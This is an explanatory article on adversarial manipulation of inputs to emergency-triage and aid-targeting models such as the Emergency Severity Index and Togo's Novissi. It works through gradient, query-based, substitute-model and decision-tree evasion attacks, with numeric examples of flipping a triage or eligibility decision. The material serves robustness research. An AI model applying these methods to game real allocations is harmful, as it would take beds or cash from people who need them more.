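# Adversarial manipulation of inputs to AI systems for emergency triage and humanitarian aid

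## How triage and aid systems turn inputs into decisions

Adversarial manipulation is the deliberate alteration of an AI system's input data to produce the output the manipulator wants. In emergency medicine and humanitarian aid, those outputs help determine who gets scarce resources, such as an emergency department bed or a cash transfer. Raising a recorded heart rate by a few beats per minute, or leaving one asset off a household form, may be enough to move a case across the threshold between immediate help and delayed or no help.

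The systems use very different technology but share a pipeline. Patients, applicants, staff or instruments supply data about a case. A model turns the data into a score, which may be a predicted income, a probability or an urgency level. The institution then either compares the score with a threshold, the score at which the decision changes, or ranks all the cases and works down the list until capacity runs out. A case with data *x* receives a score *s* = *f*(*x*), and the institution serves the case if *s* reaches the threshold *τ*. If there are only *k* places, *τ* is the score of the *k*-th case on the list rather than a value chosen in advance, so it can change when other people's scores change.

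### Triage on the Emergency Severity Index

Triage sorts arriving patients by urgency. Most emergency departments in the United States use the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), a scale from level 1, the most urgent, to level 5. Emergency physicians Richard Wuerz and David Eitel devised it in 1998. The Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023) sets out the current version as four questions that a nurse answers in order. A patient who needs an immediate lifesaving intervention is level 1. A patient who is confused, in severe pain or distress, or at high risk of deteriorating is level 2. For everyone else, the nurse predicts how many kinds of resource the visit will use. All blood and urine tests together count as one resource, for example, and a CT scan counts as another. Two or more resources give level 3, one gives level 4 and none gives level 5. Finally, the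 nurse checks vital signs. If an adult's heart rate is above 100 beats a minute, breathing rate is above 20 breaths a minute or blood oxygen saturation is below 92%, the nurse reconsiders the level and may assign a more urgent one.

One of the Association's teaching cases illustrates this last step. A 28-year-old woman has general abdominal pain, and her last period was eight weeks ago. Her symptoms alone would put her at level 3. But her heart rate is 120, her breathing rate is 22 and her blood pressure is 92/50, which move her to level 2 because she may be bleeding from a ruptured ectopic pregnancy. If her pulse had been recorded as 95 and her breathing rate as 18, she would not have crossed any of the algorithm's numerical cut-offs, although an attentive nurse might still have been concerned by her low blood pressure.

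Nurses and physicians apply the ESI by hand, but researchers are now testing whether AI models can assign its levels. In *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?*, Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues (2026) gave seven large language models (AI models that read and write text) the records of 39,375 patients at a university hospital in Thessaloniki. Each record included the patient's age, symptoms and any vital signs the triage physician had recorded. The researchers compared the models' levels with the physicians' using weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. A score of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The best model, from DeepSeek, scored 0.467 and the weakest 0.176. The models tended to over-triage, rating patients as more urgent than their condition warranted. The study used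 general-purpose models from 2025 with a single untuned prompt, so the scores are a poor guide to what a current or purpose-built system could do.

Human triage levels are also an imperfect yardstick. In *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index*, Sax, Warton and colleagues (2023) compared the level assigned at the door with the care each patient went on to receive, using 5.3 million adult visits to 21 emergency departments in Northern California between 2016 and 2020. The two did not match in 32.2% of visits. Patients were over-triaged in 28.9% of visits and under-triaged, meaning they were sicker than their level implied, in 3.3%, or about 176,000 visits. The index identified 66% of critically ill patients. The comparison does not allow for what nobody could have known on arrival, so it probably overstates how much of the error was avoidable.

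### Novissi: ranking places, then people

Togo, in West Africa, launched the emergency cash programme Novissi in April 2020, when Covid-19 lockdowns stopped many people from working. The government had no register of household incomes, so in the first phase, around the capital Lomé, it used occupations listed in the voter roll to identify and pay informal workers. Later that year it extended the programme to poor rural areas with the charity GiveDirectly. *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2022) describes the method that replaced occupation for selecting recipients.

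The team started with estimates of the relative wealth of every 2.4-by-2.4-kilometre square in Togo, which a machine-learning model had derived from satellite images. The team then averaged these estimates within each canton, the country's smallest administrative unit, weighting them by population. The 100 poorest of the 397 cantons became eligible.

To rank individuals within those cantons, the team surveyed 8,915 mobile subscribers by phone in September 2020. It used their answers to compute a proxy means test, a formula that estimates a household's poverty from easily observed facts such as its assets. It then trained a machine-learning model to predict that estimate from roughly a thousand features of each person's phone records, such as where they made calls, how much mobile data they used and how they moved mobile money. *Using Mobile Phone and Satellite Data to Target Emergency Cash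 Transfers*, a January 2021 summary by Innovations for Poverty Action, reports that the model scored 5.7 million subscribers and that people in the chosen cantons with predicted consumption below $1.25 a day had priority.

Aiken and colleagues report in the main text of their article that the money reached about 29% of people in the eligible areas, but in their methods section they give the figure as 29% of those who registered. The second version is more consistent with the count by Innovations for Poverty Action of roughly 57,000 places for some 580,000 residents, or about one in ten.

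Aiken and colleagues then used the survey data to simulate how well the ranking found the poorest 29%. The phone-based model missed 53% of them, while other rules open to the government at the time missed between 59% and 78%. The survey had not measured consumption, so the study used the proxy means test to estimate who was poor. That test explains only about 48% of the variation in consumption, so the true share of the poorest whom the model missed could be higher or lower than 53%. Many people never reached the model, because only about 40% of those eligible tried to register, and 28% of people who tried did not succeed.

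Both systems therefore make errors on a large scale even without an attack, and those errors are the baseline for judging any harm from manipulation.

### One person's gain is another's loss

In the Novissi simulation, the number of places equals the number of people in the target group, so each poor person the model misses leaves a place for someone less poor. Manipulation can also shift places from one person to another. Suppose ten people apply for three places, which go to those with the lowest predicted consumption. If applicant D gains a place by altering some of the data behind the prediction, another applicant loses one.

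| Applicant | Prediction from honest data | Gets a place? | Prediction after D's change | Gets a place? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $0.90 | yes | $0.90 | yes |
| B | $1.05 | yes | $1.05 | yes |
| C | $1.18 | yes | $1.18 | no |
| D | $1.22 | no | $1.16 | yes |
| E to J | $1.30 or more | no | $1.30 or more | no |

D's margin, the distance between a case and the threshold, was four cents, so a fall of six cents was enough to cross it. C's data did not change, and C cannot find out what happened. If the programme had paid everyone below $1.20 without capping the number of recipients, D's change would have added one payment to the budget and C would have kept the money.

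Based on the figures for Novissi, a model choosing 290 recipients from 1,000 registrants would reach 47% of the poorest 290 and miss about 154 of them. If 20 people from outside this target group manipulated their way in, they would push out the 20 recipients nearest the cut-off. Assuming 47% of those 20 are among the poorest, as on the list as a whole, about nine more poor people would lose out. The miss rate would rise from 53% to 56%, a change an auditor would struggle to see. With 200 manipulators, it would reach about 85%, which is worse than the 71% expected from a lottery.

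In an emergency department, patients who are passed over lose time. Suppose eight level-3 patients are waiting and a bed comes free every 20 minutes. If a new arrival with a falsely high pulse reading gets level 2, that patient goes in first and each of the eight waits 20 minutes longer. Sax and colleagues found that 61% of visits fell in level 3, so a patient wrongly assigned level 2 will often go ahead of many others.

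### Perturbations, budgets and access

A perturbation is a deliberate change to an input. If the honest record is *x*, the manipulated one is *x* + *δ*, and the perturbation budget, *ε*, is the largest *δ* that the analyst assumes the attacker can manage. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018) attacked three classifiers of medical images and limited the change to any pixel value to *ε* = 0.02, too little for a person to notice. For forms and records, the effort or sacrifice a change requires is often a better measure than its size. Leaving a motorcycle off a list of assets and selling it change the record in the same way, but selling it means giving up the motorcycle.

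Attacks also differ in timing. *Poisoning* corrupts the data used to train a model, while *evasion* changes the input to a model already in use. *Key Technology Considerations in Developing and Deploying Machine Learning Models*, a review of machine learning in radiology, draws this distinction for clinical systems. False answers in the September 2020 survey would have poisoned the Novissi model for everybody, whereas a false home canton at registration would have been evasion for one person's benefit. Evasion requires much less of the attacker, who only needs to be able to submit data and needs no access to the training data or the computers that run the model. The attacks discussed from here on are evasion attacks.

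An attack's success also depends on what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the model's internals, while a black-box attacker can only submit inputs and see outputs. Finlayson and colleagues tested a white-box attack and a black-box attack that did not use even the target's outputs. For the black-box attack, they built perturbations on a separately trained model of the same design and applied them to the target. The target classifier's accuracy on photographs of skin lesions fell from 87.6% to zero under the white-box attack and to 37.9% under the black-box attack. Keeping the model secret therefore gave some protection, but hardly enough to rely on. Linear models are also vulnerable despite their simplicity, as *Decorrelative network architecture for robust electrocardiogram classification* notes, and many proxy means tests are linear formulas.

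The ESI and Novissi lie near opposite ends of this range. Anyone can read the ESI's cut-offs in the handbook, so its written rules are white-box to every patient and nurse. Novissi's researchers gave the government and GiveDirectly only a list of eligible people, without the poverty scores. The scores also came from phone records for March to September 2020, before the rural expansion began, so applicants had little chance to adjust their calling habits. However, Aiken and colleagues thought that people might game a simpler rule based on phone spending if a government used it repeatedly.

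### Manipulation, mistakes and drift

A pulse of 101 in a record may come from a sick patient, a nurse's mistake, a loose sensor or someone who wanted a higher triage level. The model gives the same score in every case. Only intent separates manipulation from error, and Finlayson's *FAQ on Medical Adversarial Attacks Policy Paper* (2019) accordingly defines an attack as any way of crafting one's data to influence the algorithm that processes it. Under this definition, choosing the most favourable of several genuine photographs would count as an attack.

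Many honest input errors occur in cases far from any decision threshold and don't change the outcome. A manipulator looks for a change that moves a case across a threshold, so a model's accuracy on ordinary cases is weak evidence of how it will perform on manipulated ones.

A third problem is drift, in which the data change over time even though nobody is trying to mislead the model. People get poorer or richer, and their phone use changes from season to season. When Aiken and colleagues tested a model or phone records about 18 months out of date, precision (the share of recipients who belonged to the target group) fell by 10 to 14%, nearly as much as the method had gained over choosing by geography. An administrator could easily mistake such a fall for gaming, or attribute the effects of real gaming to drift.

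### Who would manipulate an input, and why

Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues argued early on, in *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (*Science*, 2019), that incentives make medicine a likely target. In American medical billing, doctors and hospitals want higher payments, while insurers want lower ones and increasingly screen claims with machine learning. People already shape the inputs to this screening. Some upcode, which means billing for a costlier service than the one delivered. Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues also describe a subtler practice in which every code on the claim is true. The Endocrine Society advised doctors not to bill for metabolic syndrome in patients with obesity, because that combination was likely to be denied, and to list the component diseases instead.

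The authors argued that it is a short step from there to software that searches for the best-paying combination of codes. Manipulation would be easier in medicine because experts often disagree about the right diagnosis, which leaves plenty of borderline cases to exploit, and because hospitals are slow to update their software. The motive could also be to help a patient. The authors imagined a doctor who types particular codes or phrases into a record so that an insurer's algorithm will approve a painkiller the patient desperately needs.

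The argument went beyond the evidence, and its authors acknowledged that cutting-edge attacks had yet to turn up in health care. In the *FAQ on Medical Adversarial Attacks Policy Paper*, Finlayson wrote that attacks were "nowhere close" to the biggest concern about machine learning in medicine, and that shifts in the data and discriminatory bias were much bigger concerns. Finlayson also doubted that many people would attack diagnostic systems to hurt patients, since pacemakers had been open to hacking for over a decade and few people had tried. On this view, it is more useful to ask whether the people who supply the data want something different from the people who run the algorithm.

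Since 2019 the number of systems that fail this test has grown. Finlayson then regarded attacks on images as hypothetical, knowing of no insurer or regulator that used image classifiers for approvals. By the end of 2020 Togo was allocating cash with a model of phone use. *Humanitarian AI* (Spencer, 2021) describes aid agencies using AI to map terrain from satellite images and to predict hazards, population movements and food insecurity. *Poverty Mapping* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats aid targeting as a regular use of phone data, as a complement to surveys. Language models also take free text as input, which any patient can supply. The absence of sophisticated attacks in 2019 is weak reassurance today, because far fewer of these systems existed then.

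Applicants for aid have the clearest motive. They know their own circumstances, supply part of the data, and receive money if they alter it successfully. A patient who exaggerates pain to be seen sooner is in a similar position. Fraudsters want to collect the same payments many times, which is harder when each registration needs its own voter card and SIM card, as in Novissi.

Staff may instead push for lower urgency ratings. The Emergency Nurses Association describes colleagues pressing triage nurses to downgrade patients when a department is crowded or short of staff, and calls the practice dangerous and not uncommon. It also warns against using ESI levels to manipulate performance measures such as the time from arrival to an electrocardiogram. Downgrading produces under-triage, which is more likely than over-triage to result in death. Payers can also benefit from lower severity ratings.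 Finlayson and colleagues described a hypothetical insurer that perturbs mildly positive eye scans to reduce the number of operations it must cover.

Local officials could manipulate inputs to win aid for a whole community at once. Rural Novissi admitted or excluded entire cantons, so an official who could make one canton look poorer would have opened the programme to everyone registered there. Such an official could falsify local reports if they were used to rank cantons, but satellite estimates involve no form to falsify.

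Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues do not discuss hostile states or pranksters, who do not fit the billing model. A state at war might want to hide damage to a town from relief planners, or to empty a city with a false alarm. Spencer, writing mainly about surveillance, observes that parties to conflicts have increasingly cheap access to AI tools. A prankster may want only the spectacle. Neither needs a particular person to get the last available place, so they can search all the records for the case closest to the cutoff, whereas an applicant has only their own record to alter.

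## Why a small change can reverse a decision, and how it is found

A case close to the threshold needs only a small change to cross it. When the score is a weighted sum, as in many proxy means tests, a short calculation gives the exact size of that change. That calculation doesn't work for neural networks or decision trees, so an attacker has to search for the change instead. Researchers devised most of the search methods between 2014 and 2019 and still use them.

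### The smallest change to a weighted sum

Suppose a model multiplies each of a case's *n* features by a weight, then adds up the results and a constant *b*:

*s* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*, or *w*·*x* + *b* for short.

If *b* includes the threshold, the decision changes at *s* = 0 and the case's margin is |*w*·*x* + *b*|. A perturbation *δ* changes the score by *w*·*δ*. To reach the threshold, the attacker needs a change as large as the margin and opposite in sign to *s*.

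The cheapest way to do this depends on the budget. One common budget limits the total distance that the record moves, meaning the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A given distance changes the score most when the attacker divides it among the features in proportion to their weights. The score then changes by the distance times ‖*w*‖₂, the Euclidean length of the weights, which is √(*w*₁² + … + *w*ₙ²). The shortest distance to the threshold is therefore

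|*w*·*x* + *b*| / ‖*w*‖₂.

In geometric terms, as Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) explain in *DeepFool*, the attacker follows the perpendicular from the case to the decision boundary.

Another budget lets every feature move by up to *ε* and no further. Each feature can then change the score by at most *ε* times its absolute weight, and all of them together by *ε* times the sum of the absolute weights, ‖*w*‖₁. The smallest *ε* that reaches the threshold is

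|*w*·*x* + *b*| / ‖*w*‖₁.

To lower a score as far as this budget allows, the attacker moves every feature by the full *ε*, down where the weight is positive and up where it is negative. If only one feature can change, it must move by the margin divided by its absolute weight to reach the decision threshold.

### A patient 0.12 above the threshold

An invented triage formula uses four standardised features, each measured in standard deviations above or below the average patient. The weights are 0.9 for heart rate, 0.7 for breathing rate, −0.8 for oxygen saturation and 0.5 for age. Saturation has a negative weight because low oxygen makes a case more urgent. One patient scores 0.12 above the "urgent" threshold. The absolute values of the weights sum to 2.9, and the Euclidean length of the weights is √2.19, or about 1.48. The table gives three ways to lower this patient's score to the threshold,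 with the changes measured in standard deviations.

| Feature | Weight | Equal change to every feature | Shortest total distance | Heart rate only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate | 0.9 | −0.041 | −0.049 | −0.133 |
| Breathing rate | 0.7 | −0.041 | −0.038 | 0 |
| Oxygen saturation | −0.8 | +0.041 | +0.044 | 0 |
| Age | 0.5 | −0.041 | −0.027 | 0 |
| Total distance | | 0.083 | 0.081 | 0.133 |

Any slightly larger change reverses the decision. If one standard deviation of heart rate is 20 beats a minute, changing every feature by the same number of standard deviations lowers heart rate by less than one beat a minute. Changing heart rate alone requires a drop of 2.7 beats, or 3 in whole numbers. The decision would be much harder to reverse for a patient whose score is 1.5 above the threshold, because every feature would have to shift by more than half a standard deviation, which is over 10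 beats for heart rate.

Real records restrict the attacker's options. The attacker can't change a patient's age, so the other three features have to move by 0.05 standard deviations each. Charts also use whole numbers. If one standard deviation of breathing rate is 5 breaths a minute, a change of 0.05 standard deviations is a quarter of a breath, which is too small to enter. The attacker can still record one breath a minute fewer, which moves the feature by 0.2 standard deviations and lowers this patient's score by 0.14, more than the attack needs. Two nurses counting the same patient's breaths could easily differ by that much. Rules about which values can occur together in one record restrict the attacker further.

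### Why many features help the attacker

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) used the same arithmetic to explain why image classifiers are so easy to fool. If the weights have an average absolute value of *m*, changing all *n* features by *ε* in the right directions changes the score by *εmn*. The effect on the score therefore grows with the number of features, even though the limit on each feature's change stays the same. A photograph has tens of thousands of pixel values or more, so changes too small to see can add up to a large change in the output.

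Models with more features usually have smaller weights, so a fair comparison holds the spread of scores constant. Suppose the features are independent and standardised, the weights are equal, and patients' scores have a standard deviation of 1. Each of the *n* weights is then 1/√*n*, and together they sum to √*n*. If a patient's score is 0.1 from the threshold, an attacker has to move each feature by 0.05 standard deviations when there are four features, but by only about 0.003 when there are a thousand.

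Random errors of the same size shift the score far less, because most of them cancel out. With a thousand features, a change that pushes the score in the same direction through every feature shifts it about 32 times as far as a typical random change.

A large number of features helps an attacker only if the attacker can control them separately. Novissi's phone model used roughly a thousand features, but many of them derive from the same calls and payments, and no subscriber could adjust them one by one. The number of features therefore does not make the model as exposed as an image classifier.

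### Following the gradient

A neural network's gradient lists how fast the output changes as each input feature increases. For small changes to a given case, these rates act like the weights of a linear model, even though the network has no single set of weights linking each input to the output. An attacker with white-box access can compute the gradient in one backward pass through the network.

The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in the same paper, uses it once. The attacker starts from a loss *L*, a number that grows as the model's output gets further from the correct answer *y*. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, keeps only the sign of each entry, and moves every feature by *ε* in that direction:

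*x*′ = *x* + *ε* · sign(∇ₓ*L*(*x*, *y*)).

This gives exactly the equal change in the table above for a weighted sum, and an approximation that is often good enough for a network. Goodfellow and colleagues tested it on handwritten digits whose pixels run from 0 (no ink) to 1 (full ink), using *ε* = 0.25. A linear classifier that had told 3s from 7s with 1.6% error misclassified 99% of the altered images. A neural network for all ten digits misclassified 89.4% of them, with an average confidence of 97.6%. A change of 0.25 is visible, but people can still read the digits easily.

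A single step can overshoot or follow a slope that soon changes direction. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues instead looked for the smallest change that would reverse the decision. Their method approximates the model by its tangent at the current point, applies the minimum-distance formula to that tangent, moves there and repeats until the decision changes. It then extends the movement by 2% to carry the input over the boundary. Against GoogLeNet, an image classifier, the average perturbation was 0.19% of the image's length (the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values). The single-step fast gradient sign method needed 4.7%, about 25 times as much, to fool the same network on 90% of images. Testing a model with only a single-step attack can therefore greatly overestimate its robustness.

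Projected gradient descent has become the usual test for models whose gradients are available. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the update as

*x*ᵗ⁺¹ = Π(*x*ᵗ + *α* · sign(∇ₓ*L*(*x*ᵗ, *y*))).

The attacker takes a small step of size *α*, recomputes the gradient at the new point and steps again. The projection Π brings the record back inside the budget after each step. When the budget limits each feature to *ε*, the projection cuts off any excess:

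Π(*z*)ᵢ = min(max(*z*ᵢ, *x*ᵢ − *ε*), *x*ᵢ + *ε*),

where *x* is the original record. The fast gradient sign method is the special case of one step with *α* = *ε*.

For the triage patient, let *ε* be 0.05 and *α* be 0.02, with age free to change. The first step lowers the score by 0.058, and the second brings the total reduction to 0.116, just short of the 0.12 required. A third full step would move every feature 0.06 from its original value, so the projection limits the change to 0.05. The score has now fallen by 0.145, and the patient is no longer classified as "urgent".

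On a curved loss surface, the search can stop at a point where the loss is higher than at nearby points but not the highest within the budget. Attackers therefore restart from random points inside the budget and keep the result with the highest loss. When Mądry and colleagues did this 100,000 times for each of several images, the runs ended at widely separated points with very similar losses. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. This pattern was observed in image networks, and it does not rule out a point with a much higher loss that none of the runs found.

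How well the method works also depends on its settings. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (Rajhans and Khawarev, 2026) tested it on tables of network-traffic data, which resemble triage and household records more than photographs do, and averaged a neural network's accuracy over budgets from zero to 0.3 standard deviations. The one-step method left average accuracy at 71.3%. Ten steps of projected gradient descent left it at 76.1% with a step size (*α*) of 0.01, and at 67.4% with a step size of 0.1. The paper attributes the weak attack at 0.01 to clipping by the projection. A simpler explanation is that ten steps of 0.01 add up to at most 0.1, a third of the largest budget. An evaluator who used only the smaller step size would have overestimated the model's robustness.

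### Searching from outside

Most people who supply data to a triage or aid system cannot see its gradients, but they can estimate the gradients if the system reveals its scores. The simplest method is to change one feature slightly, note how the score changes, and repeat for every feature. A weighted sum of *n* features has *n* weights and one constant, so *n* + 1 well-chosen queries reveal the whole formula. The four-feature triage score therefore takes five queries.

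Images have too many pixels for testing them one at a time to be practical, so Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, changed all the pixels at once. They added a random pattern to the image, subtracted the same pattern from the original, and compared the two scores for the class they wanted. Patterns that raised the score got a positive weight, and those that lowered it got a negative weight. The weighted average of many patterns approximates the gradient, which they used in projected gradient descent.

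The results show how much more work an attacker must do when the system reveals less. Each attack had to make an image classifier choose a specific wrong label without changing any pixel by more than 0.05.

| What the attacker sees | Success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities for all labels | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| Top label and its probability | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| Top label only | 90% | 2.7 million |

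Hiding the scores multiplied the number of queries by more than 200 but barely lowered the success rate. Ilyas and colleagues quote a price of $2.40 per thousand queries for one commercial image-checking service. At that price, 2.7 million queries would cost about $6,500.

A later method made much better use of bare decisions. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, start from an input that already gets the decision the attacker wants, such as another patient's record with a "not urgent" result. The search then runs as follows:

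1. Mix this record with the original and keep halving the interval between them until the mixture lies almost on the decision boundary.
2. Try many small random changes around that point and note which side of the boundary each one falls on.
3. Average the changes, counting those on the wanted side as positive and the others as negative. The average points roughly straight across the boundary.
4. Step in that direction, then return to the boundary by halving the interval to the original record.
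5. Repeat, so that the altered record moves closer and closer to the original.

An earlier method, Boundary Attack, discarded every trial that fell on the unwanted side of the decision boundary. Chen and colleagues also use those trials, which is one reason their method needs fewer queries. They prove that the estimated direction approaches the true one as the random changes shrink, if the boundary is smooth.

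Triage records are easier to search than images because they have few fields and coarse values. Six queries are enough to find a cut-off among 64 possible heart rates. A nurse whose screen updated the suggested level after each entry could run such a search in a minute. An applicant for cash who may apply only once learns only whether that application succeeded. The number of tries and the amount of feedback therefore matter more in these systems than the sophistication of the method. Chen and colleagues observe that a system can check for long runs of nearly identical queries.

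An attacker can also do most of the work on a substitute for the target model. *Towards Query-Efficient Black-Box Adversary with Zeroth-Order Natural Gradient Descent* (2020) summarises the standard procedure. The attacker collects the target's outputs for a set of inputs, trains a substitute model to reproduce them, attacks the substitute with white-box methods, and submits the resulting inputs to the target. An attacker who can obtain similar training data may not need the target's outputs. For example, if an agency fitted a proxy means test to a survey that outsiders can also obtain, an outsider could fit a close copy without submitting any forms.

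Attacks developed on a substitute model succeed less reliably than those that query the target directly. Ilyas and colleagues note that they often fail to transfer to the target, especially when the attacker wants one particular wrong answer. In the skin-lesion experiment by Finlayson and colleagues, the transferred attack also did less damage than the white-box attack. Part of this difficulty disappears when a decision has only two outcomes, such as eligible or ineligible, because the only possible wrong answer is the one the attacker wants.

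### Decision trees

Neither gradient method works against decision trees, a common choice for tabular data. A tree sends each case through a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether heart rate is above 100, until it reaches an end point, or leaf, that holds a number. An ensemble combines the numbers from many trees. Its score stays flat between cut-offs and jumps at them, so the slope is zero almost everywhere and doesn't show which change would alter the score. If the only cut-off for heart rate is 100, reducing a recorded pulse from 130 to 110 changes nothing, while reducing it from 101 to 100 may reverse the decision.

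Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, proved that finding an input that puts an ensemble's score on a chosen side of the threshold is NP-complete in general. No known method is fast for every problem of this kind. In practice, however, they could often solve it exactly by turning the trees into a list of constraints:

- A variable for each test records whether the altered case passes it, and the answers have to be consistent. A pulse below 90 is also below 100.
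- Exactly one leaf in each tree is active, and it has to match the answers on the path leading to it.
- The values of the active leaves have to add up to a score on the other side of the threshold.

A general-purpose optimisation program then finds the smallest change that satisfies all the constraints. It only has to consider values just across a cut-off, because going further makes the change larger with no benefit. The constraints can also include rules about which features go together. *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (2019) adds that the same program can minimise any linear cost. An analyst could therefore minimise the money or effort that the changes would require of an applicant, instead of their numerical size.

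The exact search can take a long time on large ensembles, so Kantchelian and colleagues also offer a faster, greedy method, which repeatedly changes the single feature that moves the score furthest until the decision flips. *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles* (2024) describes another way to save time, which is to treat leaves as points in a network, link leaves from different trees if one record could reach both, and search the network for a combination of leaves that changes the result.

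Small changes can fool tree-based models even though their output changes only in steps. Kantchelian and colleagues tested how easily seven kinds of model for telling handwritten 2s from 6s could be fooled, using 100 images that every model classified correctly. Boosted trees and random forests, the two main kinds of tree ensemble, made errors on only 0.25% and 0.20% of ordinary test images. Yet they could be fooled by smaller changes than the other models, on each of four measures of size. Even the linear classifiers, which made at least six times as many errors on ordinary test images, were harder to fool.

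Testing with the wrong attack can hide this weakness. Rajhans and Khawarev (2026) attacked boosted trees that detected phishing websites with 98.1% accuracy. A method that estimates gradients by nudging each feature left average accuracy at 98.0%, because the nudges almost never crossed a cut-off. Ten times as many steps did not help, and a tester who ran only this attack would have declared the model robust. A random search, which tries bigger changes and keeps those that help, cut average accuracy to 36.2% with only 150 queries per case. These are single runs on 300 cases, and some of the altered records may be impossible in reality, but a gap of more than 60 percentage points between two attacks on the same model is too large to dismiss.

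Health researchers have barely begun to study deliberate attacks. *A scoping review of robustness concepts for machine learning in healthcare* (Balendran, Beji and colleagues, 2025) examined 274 studies of how well medical models withstand disturbances. The studies that tested deliberate attacks did so only on deep learning, mostly with images. None tested attacks on the tree ensembles, linear models and other simpler methods that made up more than a third of the applications in the review.

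### Why clear cases are vulnerable too

The heart-rate example is possible because any rule with a threshold has borderline cases. Even if all four weights were medically sound, a small change could easily move a patient's score from 0.12 above the threshold to below it. It is harder to explain why tiny changes also reverse decisions on cases that look clear to a person, such as when a classifier labels a slightly altered photograph of a truck as a car.

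Early accounts blamed this weakness on extreme nonlinearity and overfitting, in which a model learns accidental details of its training data. In 2014 Goodfellow and colleagues argued instead that networks are too close to linear and have too many inputs. Their main evidence was that a method designed for weighted sums worked well on deep networks. They also found that attacks carried over between models as their theory predicted. When a deep network and a simple linear classifier both misread an altered digit, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time. The rate was 54.3% for the deep network and a strongly nonlinear model that responds only near familiar examples.

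Later measurements count against the strict version of this theory. Many networks consist of linear pieces joined at creases, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) describes a way to locate the creases along a line exactly. An image and its altered version lay on different pieces, with more creases between them than in a random direction, whereas the strict theory predicts that both would lie on the same piece. However, a surface can have many creases and still climb steadily, so this result is compatible with the success of the fast gradient sign method. Tree ensembles are a harder problem for the theory because, as Kantchelian and colleagues pointed out, they are extremely nonlinear and were easier to fool than the neural network in the same comparison.

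Another explanation is that training rewards any pattern that predicts the right answer, including faint ones that people never notice and that a small change can erase. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) traces this idea to work from 2019. For example, Goodfellow's classifier for 3s and 7s was 98.4% accurate on ordinary digits, but the perturbation that defeated it, built from the signs of its weights, looked nothing like the difference between a 3 and a 7. If this explanation is right, the fragile patterns do hold in the training data, and more data of the same kind would only confirm them.

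A third account is that the model has too little training data. A small training set leaves a slight error in every weight. On ordinary cases these errors mostly cancel, so the model appears accurate. An attacker can choose a small change to the input that makes the errors add up instead. A training set that is large enough for accurate predictions on ordinary cases may therefore be too small to make the model robust to such changes.

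The evidence suggests that this is at most part of the cause. *Vulnerability Under Adversarial Machine Learning* (Aboutalebi, Shafiee and colleagues, 2020) splits the damage from an attack into two parts. One comes from disagreement among models trained on different samples, which more data would normally reduce. The other depends on the slope of the average of those models, and remains even if they agree perfectly. Averaging networks should smooth out their individual quirks, but Goodfellow and colleagues had already found that an average of twelve still had an error rate of 91.1% under attack. Those twelve differed only in their random starting points and the order of their training, so the experiment did not test the effect of a larger dataset.

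*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) links the effect of small input changes to how networks store information. A network often has to represent more concepts than it has internal dimensions, so it gives them overlapping directions, which is called superposition. Activating one concept then slightly activates others. This rarely matters on ordinary inputs, where few concepts are active at once, but an attacker can choose a combination of concepts whose overlaps add up. The paper argues that the effect compounds as unwanted activations pass from layer to layer.

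Stevinson and colleagues tested the idea in small networks where they could control how much the concepts overlapped. They calculated the most damaging perturbation from the overlaps alone, and it closely matched the one found by projected gradient descent, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 (1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation). When the network had a separate dimension for every concept, none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded. The results also give one reason why attacks transfer between networks. Networks trained on data with strong correlations arranged their concepts in nearly the same way, and 98% of attacks carried over from one to another, compared with only 5% when the data lacked those correlations and the arrangements differed.

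The pattern was weaker in larger image classifiers. Overlap predicted the shape of attacks well when the researchers squeezed ten classes into two dimensions (a correlation of 0.89), but poorly when the network had ten dimensions (0.16). Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient to cause vulnerability but not necessary. Simpler models also show that it is not necessary, because an attacker can reverse the decisions of a four-weight triage formula or a set of boosted trees, and neither has a hidden layer in which concepts could overlap.

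## Altering patient records and household data

Most of the search methods described so far can change every feature by any amount within the perturbation budget. This works for photographs, because almost any small change to the pixels still gives a possible picture. But in clinical and household records, many combinations of values describe a patient or family that could not exist. Researchers who ignore this can report a high attack success rate using records that a data-entry program would reject.

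### Feasible perturbations

Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, express the restrictions on a table as four kinds of rule:

- *Immutability* fixes the fields that the attacker cannot change, such as an age taken from an identity card.
- *Boundaries* set the lowest and highest possible values. Blood oxygen saturation cannot exceed 100%.
- *Type* says whether a field holds a continuous number, a whole number or a category. A household has two children or three, never 2.4.
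- *Relationships* are numerical links between fields. Systolic blood pressure has to be higher than diastolic.

A perturbation is feasible if the altered record obeys every rule. Writing Ω for the set of rules and *ε* for the budget, the feasible set for a record *x* is

Δ(*x*) = {*δ* : ‖*δ*‖ ≤ *ε* and *x* + *δ* satisfies every rule in Ω}.

The attacker needs a member of this set that reverses the decision. For some records there isn't one.

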